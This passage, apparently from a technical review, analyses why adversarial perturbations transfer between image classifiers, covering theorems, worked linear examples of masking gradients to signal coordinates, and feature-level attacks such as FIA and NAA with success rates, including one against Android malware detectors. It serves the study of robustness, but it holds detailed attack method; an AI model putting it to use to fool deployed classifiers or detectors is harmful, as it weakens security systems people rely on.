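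The direction that fools every linear classifier does not fool the same network. It moves the negative example at (0, −1) straight up the middle of the strip, so the example never leaves it. (Charles and colleagues give a similar counterexample, but the network they print assigns all three examples to the same class.) The vector from (0, −1) to (1, 1) does fool the network. It also fools every linear classifier that separates the examples, because a linear score that rises between two points keeps rising beyond them.

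The researchers found a similar asymmetry on MNIST. They trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each on 10,000 randomly chosen images, and attacked them with an iterated gradient method. Perturbations from the networks fooled the support vector machines much more often than random noise did, but perturbations from the support vector machines fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise. The researchers suggest that perturbations transfer more easily to models with simpler boundaries.

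Demontis and colleagues found that simple models were the better surrogates, which seems to conflict with what Charles and colleagues found. The difference may come from regularisation, which was strong in the simple models that Demontis and colleagues used. Charles and colleagues don't report how strongly they regularised their support vector machines.

### Shifting an image towards the other class's average

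An attacker can compute some perturbations without a surrogate model. For example, they can average the 3s and the 7s in a dataset separately, then shift each 3 a fixed distance in the direction from the average 3 to the average 7. Tramèr and colleagues asked when such a shift also fools a nonlinear model.

They write the model's score as w·φ(x) + b, where φ turns the image into a list of features. In a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer. Their theorem has two conditions. The weights w must point partly along the difference between the class averages in feature space, with a cosine Δ well above the model's error rate. The shift in the image must also move the features mainly along that difference. Let α be the movement towards the wrong class, in units of half the distance between the two averages, and β the sideways movement in the same units. On average over the data,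 the theorem requires

α ≥ 1 + |β|(1 − Δ)/Δ

The 1 is roughly the amount needed to move a typical example to the boundary, and the rest compensates for any sideways movement that favours the correct class.

The theorem proves only that the shift fools the model with a probability above zero, which is a weak result. Its condition also seems to contain an error. A unit vector with a cosine of Δ to one direction can have a component of up to √(1 − Δ²) in a perpendicular direction, not just 1 − Δ. When Δ is 0.5, the factor multiplying |β| should therefore be about 1.7, not 1.

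The table shows the results when Tramèr and colleagues shifted MNIST 3s and 7s by an ℓ2 distance of 4. The shift left a faint "ghost" of the other digit in some images.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images | Δ | Meets the printed condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
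| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The convolutional network has the highest Δ but resists the shift best, because its features do not preserve the shift's direction. The paper gives no values for α and β, so it is unclear whether the other models would meet the corrected condition. Even so, the measured accuracies show that one simple perturbation fools very different models. The same method worked on Android malware detectors, where changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features on average cut accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

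### A task on which attacks do not transfer

Perturbations do not always transfer between two models that are accurate on a task and vulnerable to small perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear and a quadratic model that classified images of 3s and 7s. On unaltered images, gradient perturbations of length 4 transferred between the models more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two pixels at the centre of every image and allowed them to take negative values. These pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s.

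The images were altered so that the product of two central pixels predicts the class perfectly. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model can't, because neither pixel is informative without the other. After training on the altered images, the linear model was still vulnerable to ordinary gradient perturbations. The quadratic model was vulnerable to flipping the sign of just one of the two pixels, since flipping both leaves the product unchanged. Neither perturbation fooled the other model.

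Applying both changes at once fools both models, so a shared perturbation does exist here. An attacker who has only one of the models as a surrogate has no reason to find it. An attacker with both could, which is another argument for building ensembles from different kinds of model. However, the dataset is artificial, and the researchers leave open whether any real dataset behaves like this.

### Any two accurate classifiers, if the data are smooth

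Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make almost no assumptions about the classifiers and a strong one about the data. They suppose that a generator produces each image from a latent vector, a list of d random numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The generator is smooth, so that moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. (The theorem also allows more general limits.)

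Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of the images, and neither assigns much more than a δ short of half the images to any one class. For at least a fraction

1 − 1.25e^(−t²/2) − 2δ

of the images, some perturbation no longer than Lt then changes both predictions. With t = 3 and δ = 0.01, this is about 97% of images.

The proof uses a fact about the normal distribution. If a region of any shape contains at least half of the probability, nearly all the rest lies within a few units of it. The latent vectors whose images neither classifier labels "cat" form such a region, so most latent vectors of images that both classifiers label "cat" lie within three units of it. Moving one of these vectors into the region and passing it through the generator produces an image that neither classifier labels "cat". The perturbation is the difference between this image and the original.

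Three units is a short distance only if the latent vectors are long. A latent vector with d entries typically has a length of about √d, which is 10 when d = 100 and 100 when d = 10,000.

A more serious problem is that the perturbed image is itself a natural image from the generator, so it may really belong to the class the models now predict. The theorem holds for any accurate classifier, including a perfect one, which changes its answer only when the true class changes. The theorem therefore proves that two models can change their answers together, but not that they make the same mistake. Fawzi and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that if natural images really came from a smooth generator with a very large latent space, small perturbations would fool human vision too.

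The guaranteed perturbations are also much larger than real ones. Fawzi and colleagues tested a related bound for single classifiers, using generators with 100 latent numbers. On CIFAR-10, the bound implies that a quarter of images have a perturbation no longer than 10% of the typical image's length. For two undefended networks, the measured figure was about 0.02%. On photographs of house numbers, the bound was 36% and the measured figures were between 0.4% and 1.4%. The theorem therefore can't explain why perturbations as small as the measured ones transfer. It also doesn't help an attacker find a perturbation, because each image needs its own and the proof gives no practical way to compute it.

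*A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Chen and Liu) also starts from the geometry of the data, assuming that natural images lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible images. Each classifier's score is the product of two factors, one that depends on the class and one that changes sign a short distance from the surface. If the surrogate and the target have exactly the same second factor, then for any image from the region whose classes the surrogate has learned, every perturbation that fools the surrogate also fools the target. This holds even if the surrogate is wrong about much of the other data, which is consistent with the success of crude surrogates in the early attacks by Papernot and colleagues.

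However, this guarantee depends almost entirely on the assumption that both models share this factor. Chen and Liu give conditions under which no perturbation transfers when the second factor is different. The guarantee also weakens when they replace their constructed classifiers with ReLU networks that closely approximate them. The perturbation will then lower the target's confidence but may not change its prediction.

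### What gradient training finds

Training favours some accurate classifiers over others. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, use this bias to prove a much stronger result for two-layer ReLU networks with output weights of either sign. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once gradient flow classifies every training example correctly, the direction of the network's weights converges to one that satisfies the optimality conditions of a max-margin problem. The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class.

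Vardi and colleagues consider a training set of m inputs in d dimensions, each of length √d, where the dot product of any two different inputs is at most p in absolute value. They prove that a single vector z, proportional to the signed sum Σyᵢxᵢ, changes the prediction on every training example when it is subtracted from positive examples or added to negative ones. If each class makes up a fixed share of the data, z has a length of order √(d/m). Since z depends only on the dataset, it fools every two-layer network that gradient flow can reach, whatever the network's width or starting weights. The researchers connect this result to transfer.

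This happens because training makes each hidden unit's weight vector a sum of training inputs. In units that raise the output, positive examples have a plus sign in the sum and negative examples have a minus sign. In units that lower the output, the signs are reversed. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, terms from different examples barely interfere. Subtracting z therefore reduces the input to every unit that raises the output and increases the input to every unit that lowers it.

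The theorem covers only datasets with at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) examples. Two random inputs with 784 coordinates typically have a dot product of about 28, and with p = 28 the limit is nine examples. An extension covers larger datasets if the examples with the smallest margin meet the same conditions. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions and far more examples than the theorem allows, one vector still changed the predictions for all examples near the smallest margin, and these examples made up at least 92% of the data. But the inputs and labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them. Like the theorem, the experiments concern training examples and not new ones.

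Accurate networks that resist z also exist, so perfect accuracy on the same data is not enough for transfer. Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d examples, half of them in the positive class. Each example has a single nonzero coordinate, equal to √d, in a different position. One network has a hidden unit for each example, with a threshold high enough that the other examples fall far short of activating it. No perturbation shorter than √d/2 (14 for d = 784) changes any of its predictions. A similar network without the thresholds gives the same outputs on the training examples, but a signed sum of length 2 fools it on all of them.

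In the network without thresholds, the gradient can also miss a perturbation that exists. At a training example, one unit is active and every other unit is exactly at the point where it would switch on. By the usual convention, those other units have a slope of zero, so the gradient depends only on the active unit. The gradient's cosine with the signed sum is then 1/√784, or 0.036, and a step along the gradient can bring the score down to zero but never below. If the attacker instead starts from a random point nearby, as in PGD, about half of the other units switch on and the cosine rises to about 0.7.

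That network is only an illustration, and gradient flow would not converge to it exactly. For the networks that gradient flow does reach, the weight formula implies that the gradient of the score at each training example has a positive dot product with the signed sum. But the cosine between them may be tiny, and two gradients that each lie within 90 degrees of the same vector can still be more than 90 degrees apart. The theorem therefore proves that these networks share an adversarial perturbation, but not that a perturbation along one network's gradient fools another network.

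### Networks that average their features

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the trained weights more precisely. Its data form k clusters whose centres are perpendicular to each other and have length √d. Each example is a centre plus random noise, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The paper proves that gradient descent from small random weights gives every hidden unit for the positive class nearly the same direction, that of the sum of all the positive centres. The units for the negative class do the same with the negative centres, so no unit singles out one cluster.

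The perturbation that makes this network misclassify examples is a signed sum of cluster centres. For a positive example, the attacker subtracts the positive centres and adds the negative ones, then scales the result to a length of order √(d/k). Unlike the vector from Vardi and colleagues, this perturbation provably works on nearly all new examples. In one experiment, d was 3,072 and k was 10, with five clusters in each class. For a perfectly averaging network of this size, the perturbation must have a length of about 17.5. By comparison, the centres are 78 apart, and the ordinary noise in each example has a length of about 55.

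The theorem implies that attacks transfer between models, although the paper is about robustness and its main text draws no conclusion about transfer. The centres are a property of the data distribution, so networks trained on separate samples from different random starts end up with nearly the same weight directions, and the same signed sum fools them all.

In this case, the surrogate's gradient also points roughly along the shared vector. At a positive example, all the positive units and some of the negative ones are active, so the gradient is proportional to the sum of the positive centres minus some fraction of the sum of the negative centres. If the classes have equally many clusters, the alignment between any two such networks is at least about 0.71. Near this minimum, a single step may only cancel the evidence for the correct class, leaving the input at the target's decision boundary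 but not clearly across it.

The theorem needs d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which for ten clusters could mean ten billion dimensions. The experiments suggest that averaging also occurs when this condition isn't met. It appeared in synthetic data with 3,072 dimensions and when the researchers retrained the last two layers of a CIFAR-10 network to sort the ten classes into two groups.

Whether a network learns to average also depends on its training labels. Li and colleagues prove that when a similar network is trained to predict the cluster instead of the class, each hidden unit aligns with a single centre. Converted back into a two-class classifier, this network resists perturbations up to a length of order √d, about √k times longer than those that fool the averaging network. When there are many clusters, the signed sum that fools the averaging network should therefore not fool this one,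 even though both are almost perfectly accurate on the same data.

Networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 with ten labels resisted direct attacks on a two-class task better than networks trained with two labels. If such differences in training also change which features a network combines, they could contribute to the low transfer that Hwang and colleagues measured between networks with the same architecture but different training methods.

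## What changes when only the signal-bearing coordinates are perturbed?

A surrogate's gradient mixes weights that most accurate models share with weights that reflect accidents of the surrogate's own training. An attacker can rely only on the shared weights to fool a different model, so using part of the perturbation budget on the others seems wasteful. A signal-only perturbation leaves those noise coordinates unchanged. Whether this helps the attack transfer depends mostly on the norm used to limit the perturbation and on how much memorised noise the two models share.

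### Masking the gradient

The attacker writes a mask m with one entry per input coordinate, 1 for a signal-bearing coordinate and 0 for a noise coordinate. Multiplying the surrogate's gradient g by the mask entry by entry, written m⊙g, deletes the noise part. The attacker then rescales what is left to the budget:

ℓ2: δ = ε·(m⊙g)/‖m⊙g‖₂

ℓ∞: δ = ε·sign(m⊙g), where the sign of zero is zero

Leaving the noise coordinates unperturbed allows larger changes to the signal coordinates under an ℓ2 constraint, but not under an ℓ∞ constraint, which limits the change in each coordinate to ε regardless of the others.

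The attacker can also apply the mask in another basis, for example by converting the gradient to spatial frequencies, deleting some of them and converting back. Taking the sign afterwards can restore some of the deleted frequencies. For example, the sign of a sine wave is a square wave, which has a component at three times the original frequency and a third of its strength. A frequency mask is therefore exact under ℓ2 but only approximate under ℓ∞.

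### A worked illustration

In this invented example, two linear models, a surrogate and a target, each have 1,000 inputs. Both give a weight of 1 to the same 25 signal coordinates. On the other 975, each model has its own noise weights, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Each noise weight is small, but together they have a squared length of about 975 × 0.04 = 39, compared with 25 for the signal weights. Each model's full weight vector therefore has a length of about √(39 + 25) = 8.

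Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, a step along the full gradient lowers the surrogate's margin by about 8ε. The same step lowers the target's margin by ε times the dot product of the two weight vectors, divided by 8. The signal coordinates contribute 25 to this dot product, and the noise coordinates contribute roughly zero because their products are independent and mostly cancel in the sum. The target's margin therefore falls by about 25ε/8, or 3.1ε.

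The signal-only perturbation moves each of the 25 signal coordinates by ε/5 and lowers both models' margins by 5ε. Compared with the full-gradient perturbation, it lowers the surrogate's margin less but the target's margin 60% more. An attacker who compared the two only on the surrogate would choose the full-gradient perturbation, which is less effective on the target.

The mask can help even if it misses some of the signal. A mask that deletes all the noise but keeps only 10 of the 25 signal coordinates still lowers the target's margin by √10 ε ≈ 3.2ε, slightly more than the full gradient does. But a mask that keeps a random half of all the coordinates lowers it by only 2.2ε.

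### When both models have memorised the same noise

If the two models' noise weights have a correlation of ρ, the full gradient lowers the target's margin by about (25 + 39ρ)/8 times ε. This exceeds the masked attack's 5ε when ρ is above 15/39, or about 0.38. At ρ = 1 the models are identical, and masking reduces the attack's effect by three eighths.

In general, the full gradient does better once the correlation exceeds a/(a + b), where a is the length of the signal weights and b is the length of the whole weight vector. This threshold is at most one half, because b is never smaller than a, and it falls as the models put more weight on noise. Masking can help most when the models rely heavily on noise, but less shared noise is then enough to make it counterproductive.

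Two models can develop similar noise weights by memorising the same training examples. In the two-layer networks that Vardi and colleagues studied, the trained weights are sums of training inputs, so the weight on a noise coordinate is a sum of the noise in individual examples. If two linear models weight all their examples equally and share a fraction f of them, the correlation between their noise weights is about f, because unrelated noise vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. In the illustration, masking would then help only if the training sets overlapped by less than 38%.

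Real networks don't weight their examples equally, so the 38% figure shouldn't be taken literally. But it suggests that the usual experiments, which train the surrogate and the target on the same images, underestimate how much masking could help an attacker who lacks the target's data.

Some evidence suggests that separately trained models struggle with the same examples. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) compared 60 ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, using six kinds of robust training with ten random starts each. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images, even when each model was tested at the point in training when it was most robust. For a much larger network, the figure was 1,559. If training continues, every model still has to memorise these images. This makes it plausible that the models memorise the same noise, but the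 paper did not measure whether they do, and the result may differ under ordinary training.

Another experiment suggests that much of a perturbation is not shared. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) computed perturbations on two surrogates, trained in a similar way from different random weights, and used 100 target models to estimate how well the perturbations transferred. For untargeted attacks, the two surrogates' estimates agreed in 80% of all cases, but in only 27% of cases with non-zero transferability. For targeted attacks, the figures were 82% and 14%. The high overall agreement came largely from perturbations that fooled no target. Whether a perturbation transfers seems to depend a good deal on the surrogate's random initial weights, as one would expect if each surrogate had many noise weights of its own.

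### Under a per-pixel limit

Masking has a different effect under ℓ∞. The table returns to the illustration with independent noise weights.

| Perturbation | Fall in surrogate's margin | Fall in target's margin | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, full gradient | 8ε | 3.1ε | ε |
| ℓ2, signal-only | 5ε | 5ε | ε |
| ℓ∞, full gradient | 181ε | 25ε on average | 31.6ε |
| ℓ∞, signal-only | 25ε | 25ε | 5ε |

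Both ℓ∞ perturbations move every signal coordinate by ε, so both lower the target's margin by 25ε on average. The full version also moves the 975 noise coordinates, which changes the target's margin by a further random amount with a standard deviation of ε√39, or about 6.2ε. This change may help or hurt the attack, depending on the pair of models.

Removing this variation makes an attack more reliable when the target's margin is small, but it also removes the occasional successes when the margin is large. At a margin of 20ε, the signal-only perturbation always succeeds, while the full one succeeds for about 79% of pairs. At 30ε, the signal-only perturbation always fails, while the full one still succeeds for about 21%.

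Shared noise also matters at lower correlations under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. Masking the noise coordinates doesn't allow larger changes to the signal coordinates, so any positive correlation between the noise weights makes the full gradient better on average. A correlation of 0.1 adds about 16ε to the 25ε from the signal coordinates. Mistakes in the mask also do more harm. A mask that keeps only 10 of the 25 signal coordinates cuts the effect on the target from 25ε to 10ε, whereas under ℓ2 the same mask still slightly beat the full gradient.

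Under an ℓ∞ budget, which most attacks on images use, the clear gain from perturbing only these coordinates is a smaller perturbation, with an ℓ2 length of 5ε instead of 31.6ε. If a mask also raises the success rate of these attacks, the cause must be something this linear illustration leaves out, such as how a network's gradient changes over many steps.

### Do trained networks put weight on noise?

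Theorists study this question with the feature-noise model, in which each input consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal vector whose sign gives the class, and the others contain random noise. The network applies the same filters to every patch, as a convolutional network does. Because the signal and the noise are known exactly, theorists can calculate how much of each the network learns.

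Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, used this model to study networks trained on perturbed examples. Their training attack changes the input only along the signal direction. In one version of the analysis, each hidden unit cubes its input, so an attack that removes half the signal leaves an eighth of the signal's contribution to the score. The loss on attacked examples therefore stays high even after the network has learned enough signal to classify clean inputs. The network then reduces the remaining loss by memorising the noise patches.

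They prove that the resulting network makes almost no errors on clean test data or attacked training data, but misclassifies about half or more of attacked test data. In a simulation with 20 training examples, accuracy was 98.5% on clean test data, 100% on attacked training data and 17.5% on attacked test data. So training against signal-only perturbations doesn't stop a network from relying on noise, and in this model it causes that reliance.

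Lee and Chung analyse a similar network that can represent one signal but not another. If every training example contains the signal it can learn, the network ignores the noise and becomes robust. Adding a few examples with the other signal forces it to memorise the noise in those examples. It still learns the first signal just as well, but its error rate under attack rises from near zero to at least about one half.

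The successful attack on new inputs uses noise that the network memorised from a training example, because the budget is too small to erase the signal. Restricting the perturbation to the signal coordinates would remove this noise and make the attack fail. Lee and Chung's theorem concerns the robustness of a single network, but if a second network had memorised the same noise, the perturbation should transfer to it, and the restriction would make that attack fail too.

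A larger budget reverses this conclusion. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that no classifier can have useful accuracy under attack once the budget exceeds the length of the signal vector. This is probably because the attacker can then subtract the signal and leave only noise, which looks the same for both classes. The theorem is about robustness, but this signal-only perturbation would work on any model, and the attacker wouldn't need a surrogate. It is an unusual adversarial example, though, because a person given the same information couldn't recover the class either.

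### Weak signals that look like noise

A signal between these extremes is weak enough for a small perturbation to reverse, yet common enough for networks to depend on it. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, give each class a strong feature that appears in a few patches and a weak feature that appears in all the others. The weak features are non-robust because they predict the class on ordinary data but a small perturbation can reverse them.

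Ordinary training learns mainly the weak features. Early in training, a feature's growth rate depends on the sum of its cubed strengths over the patches that contain it. In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has a strong feature of strength 2, which gives 2³ = 8, and 15 patches have a weak feature of strength 1, which gives 15 × 1³ = 15, so the weak feature grows faster. Once the network can classify the training data with the weak feature, the loss is small, and further training does little to teach it the strong one.

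The attack uses this dependence by removing the correct class's weak feature from every weak patch and adding the weak feature of a randomly chosen wrong class. It does not change the strong patches. In the simulation, this could change a patch's two weak-feature coordinates from (1, 0) to (0, 1.2) within the ℓ∞ budget of 1.2. Every other coordinate, including all the noise, stays the same.

Li and Li prove that this perturbation fools the trained network on almost all inputs. They present this as a result about robustness and only suggest that it could help explain transfer. But the perturbation depends on the data's features, not on the trained weights, so the same perturbation should fool two networks trained separately on data with those features.

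A real attacker would still have to find the weak features, and the surrogate's gradient shows only part of the swap. At the clean input, it shows that removing the correct class's feature will raise the loss, but it barely shows the benefit of adding the other class's feature, because the units that respond to that feature are almost inactive and their activation function is flat near zero. An attack with several steps is more likely to find both parts.

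A coordinate bears signal if its value is statistically related to the class, even if people can't see the relation. Li and Li compare the strong features to a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, and the weak ones to textures that people would take for random noise. A mask that keeps only the parts of an animal that people recognise would therefore remove the weak features, which this attack needs.

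One way to find the signal-bearing coordinates is to compare the class averages, since a noise coordinate has the same average in every class. Tramèr and colleagues shifted handwritten digits along the difference between class averages, which in this sense perturbs only the signal and needs no surrogate. Their theory is also the only one in this group developed to explain transfer.

However, a coordinate can carry signal even if its average is the same in every class. Suppose a coordinate is always −1 or 1 in one class and −3 or 3 in another, with both signs equally likely. Its average is zero in both classes, but its absolute value identifies the class perfectly. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study a feature-noise model in which the "noise" has a different pattern of variation in each class. They prove that memorising this noise can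 help a network classify unusual examples correctly. Their result concerns accuracy on clean data, but it suggests that a mask based on class averages can delete useful signal.

### Labels that depend on a few directions

The multi-index model describes signal without patches. The average output depends on the input only through its components along k directions u₁, …, u_k:

E[y | x] = g(u₁·x, …, u_k·x)

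Rotating the coordinates so that these directions become axes gives k signal coordinates, and the rest are noise. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2025) studies models that predict a number instead of a class. It uses squared error as the loss and limits the ℓ2 norm of the attacker's perturbation. It assumes that the noise coordinates are independent of both the output and the signal coordinates.

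Averaging any predictor over the noise coordinates provably does not increase its error under attack. An optimally robust predictor can therefore ignore the noise coordinates, and the best attack on such a predictor perturbs only the signal coordinates.

The proof considers a perturbation that depends only on the signal coordinates and the output, and leaves the noise coordinates alone. On the perturbed input, f differs from h by an amount that averages to zero over the noise. The average squared error therefore splits into two parts:

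E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − h)²] + E[(f − h)²]

The last term can't be negative, so the perturbation causes at least as much error in f as in h.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues use this argument to prove a result about robustness, but it also implies a limited form of transfer. If two predictors rely on different noise but have the same average h, the signal-only perturbation that is worst for h causes each of them at least as much average error as it causes h. The two linear models in the illustration have the same h if their noise coordinates average zero, because h is then their shared signal part.

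This argument applies to new inputs. On the training examples, the noise a model has memorised is related to the output, so the deviations needn't average to zero. Independence is also a strong assumption for photographs, where neighbouring pixels have similar values and the background is often correlated with the object.

### Estimating a mask on real images

Nobody knows which coordinates of a photograph carry the signal, so attackers need a substitute. One option is to keep the pixels where several surrogates' gradients agree. In the linear illustration, averaging two surrogates' gradients raises the effect on the target from 3.1ε to 3.7ε under an ℓ2 budget, and also deleting the coordinates where the two gradients have opposite signs raises it to 3.9ε. Such a mask keeps noise that the surrogates all memorised, which helps if the target memorised it too.

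*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) introduced AdaEA, an attack that uses such a mask. At each pixel, a surrogate's gradient is a vector with three entries, one for each colour. AdaEA computes the cosine between these vectors for every pair of surrogates, averages the cosines, and sets the ensemble's gradient to zero at pixels where the average is −0.3 or lower. A second component gives more weight to surrogates whose perturbations fool the others.

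The default attack uses two convolutional networks and two transformers. The average pairwise cosine among four vectors cannot fall below −1/3, so a threshold of −0.3 deletes only pixels where the four gradient directions almost cancel out.

Even so, the mask had a large effect on CIFAR-10. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, adding the mask to a plain ensemble attack raised the average success rate on four transformers from 23.9% to 47.6%. Adding the second component raised the rate only to 49.7%. The linear illustration predicts no average gain from masking under ℓ∞, so it can't explain this result. When the models' gradients nearly cancel at a pixel, the sign step still moves that pixel by the full amount in an almost arbitrary direction. Perhaps these movements interfere with the attack over its 20 steps. A random mask that deleted the same number of pixels would help to test whether agreement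 between the models matters.

The gain was much smaller on ImageNet, where the complete attack raised average success on eight networks from 46.4% to 49.4%. Most of the improvement was again on the transformers, whose average rose by 5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the convolutional networks.

Frequency and saliency provide two other substitutes. The *Season* attack by Wang and colleagues (not the group behind the 2026 benchmark) blurs the gradient to obtain its coarse part and treats the remainder as fine detail. It follows each part separately, then removes any overlap between the two resulting perturbations. In the fine-detail part, its saliency mask gives full weight to the 15% of pixels where the surrogate's gradient on the clean image is smallest, and a weight of 0.7 to the rest. This is nearly the reverse of a signal-only mask, since it favours the pixels that matter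 least to the surrogate.

The table gives success rates for versions of the attack based on MI-FGSM, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and 1,024 images.

| Version | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | MLP-Mixer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 89.5% | 29.9% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| With mask only | 89.7% | 31.0% | 40.9% | 53.8% |
| With separate parts | 89.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 54.8% |
| With separate parts and overlap removed | 91.4% | 36.1% | 41.6% | 56.4% |
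| With all three | 93.2% | 35.1% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

Separating the coarse and fine parts of the gradient helps most on the vision transformer, which fits the idea that fine detail in a ResNet's gradient transfers poorly to transformers. But the attack takes a full-size step for each part, so a pixel can move twice as far per iteration when both parts move it in the same direction. Some of the gain may come from these larger moves.

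The mask adds 0.8 points to plain MI-FGSM and 0.4 points to the version with the other two changes, where it makes the result on the transformer slightly worse. The method's formulas, as printed, can't explain even these small effects. The mask's weights are positive and fixed, and each step uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient, so multiplying the gradient by those weights doesn't change the step. Rescaling the gradient between steps could make a slight difference. Unless the code applies the mask differently, we can learn almost nothing about saliency masks from the ablation.

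The complete method also helps less in broader tests. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, it improved eight attacks by an average of 6.6 percentage points, but two of them accounted for more than half of the gain. In another 20 comparisons, covering five surrogates, two budgets and two attacks, the change averaged 1.1 points and ranged from −0.6 to +3.6.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks* (2023) improves transfer by dropping patches of an image, which it selects by refining a mask over many rounds. The learned masks mostly keep the main object and the regions related to it. According to the paper, training on labels leads every model to use the object, while each model uses different parts of the background. It attributes the better transfer to dropping these model-specific regions.

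But masking out the background can also make an attack less successful. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) tested masks on an attack that alters images with a generative model. The masked images looked more natural by a standard measure, but the attack's success rate fell sharply. The paper infers that classifiers recognise images partly by their backgrounds. For example, if boats in the training photographs usually appear on water, the water helps identify the class, and a mask that keeps only the boat removes signal as well as noise.

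## Does attacking a network's internal features improve transfer?

A texture or shape may appear anywhere in a photograph, so a pixel mask can't isolate it. The middle layers of a network respond to such patterns more directly. Feature-level attacks therefore usually try to disrupt the surrogate's activations in one of these layers, while still changing only pixels. If the target model responds to similar patterns, the same perturbation should disrupt it too.

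Some of these attacks transfer much better than MI-FGSM, and others are barely better. The reason the stronger ones work is less clear, because most of them also average gradients, which can improve transfer even when an attack doesn't target internal features.

### Deciding which features to disrupt

The simplest loss is the distance between the layer's activations on the clean image and on the perturbed one. An attack called NRDM maximises this distance. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compared it with MI-FGSM. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, NRDM fooled the related Inception-v4 on 60.3% of images, against 41.6% for MI-FGSM. But with VGG-16 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, NRDM did worse, at 73.6% against 80.3%.

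NRDM doesn't distinguish features that count towards the correct class from features that count against it. If a feature lowers the score for "cat", the attacker should strengthen it. NRDM's loss rewards weakening it just as much as strengthening it, and weakening it helps the network recognise the cat. Another attack, FDA, weakens activations that are above average and strengthens those below average. However, a strong activation doesn't necessarily have much effect on the prediction. FDA did about as well as MI-FGSM when transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, at 42.4%.

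Wang, Guo and colleagues' own method, the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), weights each activation by its effect on the correct class's logit. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the clean image and set a random 30% of the pixels in each copy to zero.
2. For each copy, compute how fast the correct class's logit changes with each activation in the chosen layer k.
3. Add up the 30 gradients and divide the sum by its ℓ2 length. The result, Δ, has one weight for each activation.
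4. Change the pixels with ten steps of MI-FGSM to make the following loss as small as possible:

L(x_adv) = Σ Δ ⊙ f_k(x_adv)

Here f_k(x_adv) is the list of activations in layer k on the perturbed image. Minimising the loss weakens activations with positive weights and strengthens those with negative weights. The weights stay fixed throughout the attack.

Suppose a layer has two features. On the clean image, the gradient of the correct class's logit is 2 with respect to the first and 3 with respect to the second, so an attacker using raw gradients would concentrate on the second feature. On three masked copies, the first feature's gradients are 1.8, 2.2 and 2, while the second's are 3, −2 and −1. The averages are 2 and 0, so FIA would attack only the first feature.

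Wang, Guo and colleagues argue that masking pixels changes fine detail but preserves the object's structure and general texture. Averaging gradients over the masked copies should then preserve those for the object's features, which agree across copies, and cancel those for features peculiar to the surrogate. In their pictures, the averaged gradients look cleaner and more focused on the object. But the pictures don't show whether other networks share these features, since a feature can be stable under masking and still be absent from other networks.

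In experiments, FIA transferred far better than MI-FGSM. When adversarial images made on ResNet-152 were tested on Inception-v3, FIA had a success rate of 85.3%, compared with 57.2% for MI-FGSM. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, FIA fooled each of the six other undefended networks on at least 92% of images.

### What the ablation isolates

To test the averaging, Wang, Guo and colleagues compared three losses, each of which the attacker tries to maximise:

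L₁ = Σ |f_k(x) − f_k(x_adv)|

L₂ = Σ Δ_clean ⊙ (f_k(x) − f_k(x_adv))

L₃ = Σ Δ ⊙ (f_k(x) − f_k(x_adv))

L₁ measures the total change and ignores its direction. L₂ weights the change by Δ_clean, the raw gradient on the clean image, and L₃ weights it by the average gradient over masked copies of the image. Since f_k(x) doesn't change during the attack, maximising L₃ is the same as minimising FIA's loss. L₃ did best by a large margin in every case.

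L₂ and L₃ differ only in the averaging, so the averaging must cause the difference in their results. But the ablation doesn't show that an attacker needs internal features. By the chain rule, the gradient of L₂ with respect to the pixels at the clean image is minus the gradient of the correct class's logit, so the first step under L₂ is the same as in an attack that lowers that logit. Later steps differ because the weights in L₂ stay fixed. A fuller ablation would have included a fourth loss, an ordinary classification loss with its gradient averaged over the same masked copies.

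### Weights from dimmed images

A gradient at a single image can also underestimate a feature's importance. Suppose the model's score equals a neuron's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for any higher activation. If the activation is 3, the gradient is zero, although the neuron produces the entire score. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), addresses this with an attack called NAA, which averages the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. In this example, the average gradient as the activation rises from 0 to 3 is 1/3. Multiplying it by the change in activation, 3, gives 1, the neuron's full contribution.

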